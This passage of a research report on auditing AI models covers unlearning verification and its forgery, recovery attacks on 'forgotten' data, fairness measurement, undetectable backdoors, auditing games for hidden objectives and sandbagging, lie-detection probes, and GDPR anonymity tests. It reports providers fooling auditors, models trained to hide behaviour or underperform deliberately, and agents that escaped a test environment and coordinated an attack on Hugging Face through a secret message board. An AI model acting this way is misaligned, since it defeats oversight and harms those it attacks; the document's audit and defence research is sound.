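The theorem behind this argument assumes that the forger can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data from the same population, and that the auditor tolerates some error. It proves that forgeable datasets exist, but not that the hospital's dataset is one of them.

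An auditor has to tolerate some error, because even honestly repeating a training step leaves small rounding differences. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the errors from honest repetition and compared them with the errors from forgery. For a small MNIST network, repeating a step on the same type of processor gave an error of about 10^−8, a hundredth of the error in Thudi and colleagues' forgeries. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones in the two more precise number formats tested, and at least 100 times larger in the least precise format.

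A forgery is harder to detect in Anna's case, because the hospital would have to replace only one record in each batch. With one record replaced, the forgery error ranged from about the same size as the honest error to nearly 100,000 times larger. It was smallest for records that the model predicted well, since these hardly affect the average gradient. But the hospital would have to replace Anna's scan every time it appeared, including early in training, when the model predicts most records badly.

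An auditor also needs to know which hardware the hospital used. When Suliman and colleagues turned off the optimisations that cause the variation, repeating a step on the same type of processor gave no error, but repeating it on a different type gave an error of about 10^−6. An auditor using a different type of processor would therefore reject an honest log if they tolerated errors only up to 10^−8, but might accept a forgery if they tolerated errors up to 10^−6.

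Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated the volume of possible records that could substitute for a given one. For linear regression and one-layer networks, this volume shrinks in proportion to the tolerance τ. For a broader class of models, it is at most a multiple of τ^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 100, a tolerance ten times stricter would reduce the bound by a factor of 10^50. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would need strange-looking data, which an auditor could spot. However, a forger searches for substitutes instead of drawing one at random, and Thudi and colleagues found theirs among ordinary training images. The result is therefore a better reason to set a strict tolerance than to expect forgeries to look odd.

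These findings help an auditor who has the training log, but not one who has only the weights.

Even if Thudi and colleagues' argument is right, an auditor can still show that a deletion failed. Suppose Anna's file contained a canary, such as a random nine-digit number, and the "unlearned" model completes it correctly. A model trained without her file could in principle have the same weights, but its chance of producing the number is about one in a billion.

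### Tests for failed deletions

The most direct test compares the model with one trained without the deleted data. Since that second model rarely exists, researchers use small artificial cases. The TOFU benchmark consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. A tester trains a model on all of them, applies an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, and compares the result with a model that was never trained on those authors. According to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), the MUSE benchmark uses news articles and Harry Potter books, with base models that had not been trained on them.

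These precautions matter because a model may have learned a fact from several sources. If a newspaper article in the training data also mentions Anna's illness, even a model retrained without her file could reveal it. A test based on a fact is evidence about the deletion only if the model had no other way to learn or guess that fact.

Membership inference tests can also show whether the model still treats the deleted records differently from records it never saw. Other tests try to bring the information back:

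- Rephrasing: the tester asks for the same fact in other words, in another language or as part of a role-play.
- Reading probabilities: the tester examines how likely the model considers the deleted answer, even if it no longer gives that answer.
- Light retraining: the tester trains the model briefly on related data and checks whether deleted facts return.
- Compression: the tester rounds the weights to fewer digits. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.51, rounding both to 0.5 cancels the change.

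The probabilities can reveal data that the answers do not. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model gave nonsensical answers when asked for people's postcodes and so scored 100% for forgetting. But generating answers from the probabilities of the relevant tokens recovered 97% of the postcodes.

### Recovering facts by rephrasing

Researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (1 December 2026). Their study is *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026).

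They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on all of TOFU and then used four methods to make it forget two authors. A second language model wrote prompts to recover the answers to 40 questions about those authors, using eight strategies such as role-play, claims of authority and half-finished encyclopaedia entries. It rewrote and retried prompts that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the original it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success. In the table, forget quality measures how closely a model's behaviour on ordinary questions matches that of a model that was never trained on the two authors, and higher is better.

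| Method | What it does | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Penalises the original answers | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | A simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Disrupts the model's internal representation of the deleted data | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | | 87.5% |

SimNPO had worked almost perfectly by the usual measure, but the attacks succeeded nearly as often as they did on a model that had not unlearned anything. Even simple prompts telling the model to answer from its training data succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Plain translations of the questions into seven languages recovered far less, 2.95%, although Gupta and colleagues measured success differently for those.

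The attack rates probably overstate how much the models retained. Gupta and colleagues did not report a rate for a model that had never seen the two authors, and some of the answers are easy to guess. For example, one successful attack revealed that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The automatic scoring was also unreliable. When one of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, the scoring was right on seven. In one error, it accepted a response, with a score of 0.739, that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer.

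The scores correlated closely (0.92) with a standard measure of word overlap, but this does little to validate them, because a wrong answer in the same sentence pattern also shares many words with the right one. Still, guessing cannot explain every success, since one model that had supposedly forgotten an author repeated, word for word, a 27-word answer about his parents' influence on his style. The study is good evidence that these methods left some of the data in the model, but not that they left 84.3% of it.

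### Hidden knowledge and light retraining

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget how to carry out cyberattacks. On the usual test of 1,987 four-option multiple-choice questions, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

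In several of these models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. Some methods had trained the model to scramble its calculations whenever it processed text about hacking. Others left most of the calculation intact and suppressed the answer shortly before the output. The remaining nine models passed this particular test but may still have the knowledge.

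An auditor can also search for hidden knowledge without examining neurons. In 2024, Deeb and Roger trained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. The retraining data did not include the tested facts, so those facts must still have been in the weights. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar precaution. The researchers recovered forgotten answers by shifting a model's internal activations, and they calculated the shift from data about authors other than those the answers were about.

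*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven studies to support its claim that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile retraining. The AI company Anthropic had more success by designing models before training to keep each sensitive subject in a separate module. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. However, a module for a whole subject would not help Anna unless the hospital could maintain one for each patient.

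### How a provider could pass a check dishonestly

Xue and colleagues warn that a provider can choose which test results to publish, since a model may pass one test and fail another. Gupta and colleagues found such a disagreement for a method that adds a learned prompt without changing the model's weights. As the amount of deleted data grew, the method's forgetting score stayed at about 60% on its developers' own measure, but its forget quality, which compares the model with one that never saw the data, fell from 0.266 to 0.001.

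A provider could also block the questions an auditor is likely to ask, or retrain one model for the audit and keep using the old one. If people have planted canaries to check for deletion, the provider could remove the canaries' influence and leave the influence of their other data. If the auditor relies on logs, the provider could forge them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, divided existing verification schemes into two types and designed dishonest unlearning procedures that could pass both while the model retained information from the data that should have been removed.

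### Records that make a deletion checkable

A hospital that wants to prove a deletion has to start keeping records before anyone requests one. An auditor would need:

- a cryptographic commitment to the original dataset and training log, made before the request;
- a list of every place that holds Anna's data, including duplicates, edited copies, backups and other models trained on her scans or on the old model's outputs;
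- for SISA, a record of which group each scan belonged to;
- a log of the retraining run, with its starting weights, saved checkpoints, batches and settings;
- the random seeds, software versions, number format and type of processor, so that the auditor can set a strict tolerance;
- evidence that the app now uses the retrained model.

With SISA and 20 groups, the auditor would only have to check the retraining of one group, or about a twentieth of the computation.

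Thudi and colleagues point out that protecting the old log from changes is not enough, because the hospital can write a new one. If the new log contains the same weights as the old one, the auditor can detect the copy by comparing them. But the hospital could also retrain with Anna's scans and then forge the log of that run. To prevent this, the hospital could first commit to the dataset without her scans and then generate a random seed together with the auditor. If the seed determines every batch, the hospital cannot pick substitutes afterwards. The auditor can then repeat the run or ask for a zero-knowledge proof of it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines such proofs with defences against two known forgery methods.

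Even a perfect proof of retraining covers only the dataset that the hospital committed to. If a colleague copied Anna's scan into a folder of teaching examples under another file name, and that folder is part of the dataset, the new model will still have trained on her scan. A search for identical files would miss a cropped or resized copy. The auditor would need to ask the people who assembled the data where such copies might be.

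## Fairness, robustness and hidden behaviour under different levels of auditor access

Fairness, robustness and hidden behaviour depend on what the finished model does, unlike privacy and deletion. An auditor can come close to verifying a claim about a fairness gap between two groups by running the model, but a robustness claim covers more inputs than anyone can test. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide some behaviour even from an auditor who has all the weights.

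### Three ways to measure a fairness gap

Suppose the hospital's diabetes model selects patients for a follow-up appointment. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model selects a patient and Y = 1 that the patient really has diabetes, and let A be 1 for men and 0 for women. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, use three common measures of the gap between the groups:

- Demographic parity compares how often the model selects each group: |P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=0)|.
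- Equality of opportunity compares how often it selects people who have the disease: |P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0)|.
- Equalised odds makes that comparison for people with the disease and for people without it, and takes the larger gap.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If 30% of the male patients and 20% of the female patients have diabetes, a perfectly accurate model has an equality-of-opportunity gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 0.10. Measurement cannot settle which definition applies. To close the demographic parity gap, the hospital would have to invite healthy women or skip sick men, which seems perverse, but in hiring many people would want similar selection rates for men and women.

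Equality of opportunity and equalised odds also require the true outcomes, which may be unavailable. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The hospital's records may be wrong. If its doctors have often overlooked diabetes in women, the records will list the undiagnosed women as healthy, and a model that also overlooks them will look fair.

Group labels can be missing too. An auditor might guess gender from first names, but wrong guesses usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If the groups are equally large and 10% of the labels in each are wrong at random, the auditor will on average measure 80% of the true demographic parity gap.

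An auditor with reliable labels can estimate the gap in selection rates with ordinary statistics. If the model selects 30% of 500 men and 20% of 500 women, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points.

### Testing on the wrong people

That margin of error holds only if the auditor's test cases resemble the people the model serves. More queries do not reduce the error that a mismatch causes in the measured gap. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this error can be as large as the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event.

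Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this with a model trained on Californian data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. In California, the model's demographic parity gap between the sexes was 0.01. Auditors who used the population of another US state would have misestimated that gap by about 0.13 on average. The researchers treat 0.2 as the largest tolerable gap, and an auditor using data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded it.

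They propose that the company run the model on its own data and give the auditor a protected copy of the results. The company can randomise the entries, much as Anna randomised her survey answer, or generate artificial records under differential privacy. The auditor calculates the gap from this copy and corrects for any randomisation. The data then come from the right population, but the auditor never queries the model and has to trust that the company used the real one.

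### When changing a name is not enough

Many fairness tests, including Dynaboard's, change a name or pronoun and check whether the model's answer changes. A model can also infer gender or race from details that these tests leave in place, such as an occupation or a dialect.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested for this by changing the model's internal activations instead of its input. They used texts with different gender associations to find a direction v in the activations that represents gender. For each test case with activations h, they removed the part that already lay along v and then added a chosen amount of it:

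h′ = h − ρ·v̂ + λ·v

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one, ρ is how far h already lies along it, and λ runs from −1 to 1, roughly from masculine to feminine. If the output rises or falls steadily with λ, the model's decision depends on gender.

In a simulated credit-scoring task, changing the stated gender moved the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, by less than one percentage point. Steering produced a gap of about 5 points, with men more likely to get a "bad credit" prediction. In a simulated trial, the legal model Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often than speakers of standard English. The steering score for race was 19.7.

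The results of both methods depend on the auditor's choices. When Cyberey and colleagues named the speaker's race instead of using dialect, the ordinary test of Saul-7B reversed, showing 14.7 points fewer convictions for black speakers. When they calculated the steering direction from a different dataset, the steering score fell from 19.7 to 4.6 but kept its sign. They also found that inputs with strong indirect clues to gender moved the ordinary results towards the steering results, which suggests that steering detects something real. Still, a steering score measures how much a model's answers would change if someone pushed its activations. It gives auditors a reason to look for unequal treatment of actual applicants, but does not measure how common that treatment is.

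### Providers that answer auditors differently

A provider that recognises the auditor's queries can give the auditor fairer answers than it gives its customers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies a provider that tracks the auditor's running estimate of the fairness gap and changes some answers to conceal it. The paper's auditing method compares members of different groups and still works if the provider corrupts each comparison with probability below one half, but it then needs extra queries, the number of which depends on the level of corruption.

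That condition excludes the simplest fraud, in which the provider sends all the auditor's queries to a different, fairer model. An auditor can make this harder by querying through ordinary customer accounts, so that the provider can't tell who is asking. Ajarra and Basu also find a conflict between auditing a model reliably and keeping it secret, because answers that reveal more about the model's bias can reveal more about the model itself, and someone with enough answers can train a copy.

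### A certificate for small changes

A fairness gap is an average, so a random sample can estimate it. Robustness is a claim about the worst case, such as that no slight change to Anna's scan can alter its diagnosis, and failed attacks cannot prove it. A certificate can, for a precisely defined kind of change. One widely used method, randomised smoothing, replaces the original model with a vote. The hospital makes many copies of the scan, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the model on each copy and reports the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change as long as the alteration to the scan is smaller than

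R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and it must be above one half. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The proof uses the two overlapping bell curves that also appear in audits of differential privacy. Altering the scan shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the length of the alteration, r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so no model's answer probabilities can differ much between them. In the worst case, the winning answer's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

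Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the model labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of Anna's scan "healthy". With 95% confidence, p is at least 0.988, so R is about 1.13. On a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, that covers turning one pixel from black to white, or changing every pixel by 0.5% of the brightness range. Tilting the scan or scanning on another machine would usually change it by much more. Even if the model labelled all 10,000 copies "healthy", R would be only about 1.7.

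The certificate applies to the vote on a single scan, not to the original model. It also doesn't show that "healthy" is correct. A larger σ gives a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify, so accuracy falls.

An auditor can use this method without trusting the original model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a similar guarantee for averaging over nearby inputs, which holds even if a malicious developer designed the model. They sought this guarantee because they had also proved that the auditor may be unable to tell whether the developer was malicious.

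### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company secretly builds in a backdoor, a mechanism that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application. The company could then sell rejected applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change. If the bank tested the model's accuracy on its own data, it would find nothing wrong.

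The dishonest company runs a procedure that produces a model h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.

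Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, for auditors with different access:

- Black-box access: if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has an undetectable backdoor. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist.
- White-box access: if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, a training method called Random Fourier Features has a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the complete model and its training data.

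The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The company adds a component to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of several numbers, as a signature on it. When the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so even a person who has seen many altered applications cannot make a new one. An auditor who inspects the weights might notice the extra component, which is not disguised, but could not find an input that triggers it.

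The white-box construction has no extra component. A Random Fourier Features model computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a hidden pattern. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and so the decision. The company can use the agreed code and data, because it tampers only with the random numbers. However, anyone who compares one altered input with the original can learn the key and use it on other inputs.

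The white-box theorem applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first layer stays random. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, based on a different assumption, but leave open whether such backdoors can survive the training of ordinary deep networks. They also doubt that a backdoor planted through tampered training data, the kind most experiments study, would be undetectable in this strict sense. The theorems rule out an efficient general test for whether a model is free of backdoors, but given these limits, they don't show that auditors can never find a backdoor in a commercial language model.

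Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about robustness. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust models, an undetectable backdoor for that method would let a dishonest developer produce a model in which every input has a harmful alteration nearby, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust ones. Smoothing avoids this obstacle by changing the model instead of testing it. It disables backdoors that need alterations much smaller than σ, but a developer who knows σ in advance can design a backdoor that uses larger ones.

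Light retraining does not reliably remove backdoors either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but further gradient descent never changes it. A better defence is a proof of the training run with a jointly generated random seed, as in private training. This does not help a customer who hires a company for its expertise, because the customer has no agreed code to check. Some later research, including 2025 work by Goldwasser and others cited in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), aims to remove backdoors without finding them.

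### Auditing games

Researchers use auditing games to test less formal methods of finding hidden behaviour. One team trains a model to have a secret objective or habit, and other teams try to discover it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model through an API (a programming interface) did not. This supports the case for deeper access, but because the successful team had both weights and training data, it does not show which made the difference.

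A larger experiment found less benefit from looking inside the models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained the models not to admit them. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

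With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals, by using a second language model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or altered internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. However, one of these tools, which steered the target towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

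Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent, because the agent used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A more skilled investigator might benefit more from the same access. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing their own behaviour were much easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

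Access to internals did not suffice in a harder game either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team misjudged most of the models, even after the organisers also let it retrain them. Five models and one team are too few to estimate a success rate. The opposing team had planted harmless oddities in the other models, and these caused false alarms, so deeper access can also add sources of error.

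### Trading access for queries and computation

These studies mostly compare kinds of access and hold everything else fixed. An auditor also needs test data and computing power, and may be able to get more of both when a company refuses to show its model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access, data and computing power together.

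In each experiment, the auditor is a small neural network called a probe, which learns to answer the audit question from labelled examples. The researchers varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, from its final answer to its numerical scores to its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They also varied the number of queries and the number of parameters in the probe, a proxy for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

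The probes had three tasks. In the fairness task, they estimated the demographic parity gap of 1,650 small artificial classifiers, using 4 to 100 queries for each. In the manipulation task, which used 1,500 similar classifiers, they had to detect when a developer reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The developer chose the input most similar to the auditor's that gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

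The third task tested whether the probes could detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without the instruction. The probes were given the question and reply but not the instruction.

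The table shows how much each resource helped. The fairness figures are reductions in the average error of the estimated gap. The others are changes in AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10, with larger probes | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulated answers | 0.08 from the raw score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, 0.05 from the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
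| Lies of a familiar kind | 0.13 from one hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035, with 3,000 transcripts |

Queries and computing power mattered most for fairness, because an auditor can calculate the fairness gap from the model's outputs alone, as the difference between two averages. The result for computing power probably depends on the use of probes, since an auditor can instead subtract one average from the other with almost no computation.

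Detecting manipulated answers depended on the auditor's level of access. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers performed at chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Either answer is plausible for any input, so the answer alone doesn't reveal a substitution. Access to the hidden layer nearest the input helped because that layer retains more information about what the model actually received.

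Even with every layer visible, the gains in the table bring the average AUC to only about 0.7. An auditor with the weights could do much better by running the model on the original input and comparing the answers, though Goyal and colleagues did not test that kind of access. The auditor would still have to check that the company gives its customers the same model, and cryptographic commitments are designed for that check.

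In the lie-detection task, the auditor could partly replace access with data. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts. The value of access also depended on the model. Probes that used only the text of the replies reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model, though for the latter, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model may require too much or too little access to another.

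The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose, changed their usual answer under similar pressure, or claimed the opposite of their usual self-description. With full access and all the data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the changed answers, it was 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, no better than guessing.

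When the probe had access to hidden layers, more transcripts lowered these results by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. For the changed answers, more access also lowered the score. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who reported only the 0.99 would greatly overstate how well the method detects deception in general.

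Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, in proportion to the question. Evidence for exactly how much of one resource can replace another is still limited. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs, selected by their scores on the test data, which makes every combination look better than a single run would. A different auditing method might also do more with the same resources. The contrast between tasks is more reliable because it has a clear explanation. An auditor can measure a gap in outputs from the outputs alone, but needs more than that to detect whether someone substituted them.

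### What each side wants to keep secret

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that it is the minimum. Goyal and colleagues' results partly reconcile these views. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also bases its view on practical arguments. An auditor can apply the same black-box test to different companies' models and repeat it after each update, and the company does not have to reveal its code or data. But the test cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

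*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* proposes deciding how much further access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. This requires first choosing what to presume when the evidence is inconclusive. If the hospital's model is presumed fair, the auditor must produce enough evidence to reject that presumption, so the hospital benefits from withholding access. If the model is presumed unfair, the hospital needs evidence of fairness, which gives it a reason to open its records.

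*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists several reasons for companies to refuse auditors access. The weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief who obtained them could use the model without its safeguards. Details of the architecture and training could help competitors. Training data may contain personal information that the company cannot lawfully hand over, and details of the safeguards could help someone evade them. A less respectable reason is that secrecy about training data can shield a company from copyright claims.

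Black-box access does not remove these risks, because an auditor with unlimited queries could also try to extract patients' data or train a copy of the hospital's model.

Evaluators also have information to protect. If a company sees the test questions, the questions can end up in the training data of its next model, which may then score well without being any better or safer. Questions about cyberattacks or other security matters may be dangerous to release. A company that logs every query to catch misuse also records the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. OpenAI's o3 model was available only through the company's own interface, so the benchmark's organisers evaluated it on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

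Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same for the other side. The problem exists when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The model's owner and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements mostly protect the owner and rarely protect the evaluator.

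Evaluators need to know which version of a model they tested, since a company could submit a cautious version for the audit and sell a more useful one. An inexpensive solution is to give each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators refer to it without learning anything about its design. This helps only if someone can check that the company attaches the identifiers honestly. For the harder parts of the problem, Bucknall and colleagues look to cryptography and secure hardware, which might let an evaluator run a private test on a company's private model without either side seeing the other's files.

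### An investigation with seven questions

The terms of access also determine what an auditor can find after an incident. In July 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

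The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents used a secret message board to carry out the attack together. OpenAI had asked them to examine only a limited period. OpenAI's own 37-page report covers what came before that period and the days that followed.

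Investigators can learn a lot from records under such conditions, including which agent wrote what and when. Without access to the model, they could not rerun the episode with a changed instruction to see whether the agents would still attack, or measure how often they would. Readers also cannot tell whether the report omits a subject because the investigators found nothing, because it lay outside the seven questions or because OpenAI removed it. Evaluators embedded in a company for longer could avoid some of these limits, although Goyal and colleagues note that outside auditors with less access may be more independent.

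## What regulators and standards ask developers to show

In Europe, the GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. If the hospital's model stores such information about patients, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the files it was trained on. The hospital must then have a legal basis for using the model, keep it secure and let patients exercise their rights. If the hospital can show that the model is anonymous, these duties do not apply to the model.

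### The European test for anonymity

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of such data. The EDPB answered that it does not, and that authorities have to decide case by case. They may accept that a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely ("insignificant" is the EDPB's word):

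- someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The authority must consider every means that the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The first condition concerns attackers who have the weights, and the second also covers regurgitation in ordinary use.

Some models can be judged not anonymous without any testing. For example, a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it cannot be anonymous, because it is designed to provide information about that person.

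The legal test is broader than the usual extraction test, which counts only copies of training text. The EDPB includes information that an attacker infers from the model, even if it is inaccurate, and mentions membership inference as an example. If the hospital's model said that Anna has asthma when her file says diabetes, an authority could still treat the answer as personal data. But the legal test counts only attacks that someone is reasonably likely to use, whereas DP has to hold against every attacker. The Opinion gives no number for "insignificant". A hospital that can extract a note from its model once in 3,000 tries therefore has to argue about whether anyone would try that often and what they would gain.

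### Who has to show what

The burden of proof is on the hospital as the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The authority checks whether the hospital's documents contain enough evidence for both conditions. The EDPB provides an optional, non-exhaustive list of methods that a controller can rely on, such as limiting the personal data collected for training, making the data harder to link to individuals, and testing the model against current attacks.

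If a clinic uses a model that someone else built and the model contains personal data, the clinic must itself make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed that data unlawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The EDPB expects a more detailed assessment where the clinic's use creates greater risks.

Showing that a model is anonymous can also limit the consequences of training it unlawfully. Suppose a company trained a model on records it had no right to use, then anonymized the model. If the company can demonstrate that running the model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation and that the earlier violation should not affect it. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to claim anonymity, which gives authorities a reason to examine such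 claims closely.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR. Under such a rule, the same model might contain personal data for the hospital, which can identify its patients, but not for a clinic that has no realistic way to do so.

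### The French method, decision by decision

The French data protection authority, CNIL, turned the Opinion into a procedure for model providers. It announced the procedure in July 2025 in *AI* (2025), and the version of 5 January 2026 is *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A provider makes the following decisions:

1. Does the training data include personal data? If so, the provider always has to analyse the model's status.
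2. Does the model need attack tests? CNIL lists warning signs, including names or exact birth dates in the data, unusual records, duplicates, a large model trained on little data, overfitting, training without DP, and successful published attacks on similar models. One sign can be enough. The absence of all of them does not rule out the need for a test.
3. Which attacks are realistic? The provider considers what other information an attacker could get, how much time and money that would take, and what current techniques can do. It has to include people who are not supposed to have access to the model.
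4. What can those attacks recover? The provider starts with the easiest and works towards the hardest. When one succeeds, the provider records which type of data it revealed.
5. Is the likelihood of identifying someone insignificant? If it is, the provider keeps the analysis ready for CNIL. If not, the GDPR applies to the model.
6. Could a surrounding system prevent the leak? The provider may restrict access, change the outputs or block attempts to copy the model. It then has to attack the whole system, without exception.
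7. Does the conclusion still hold? The provider should repeat the analysis as attacks improve.

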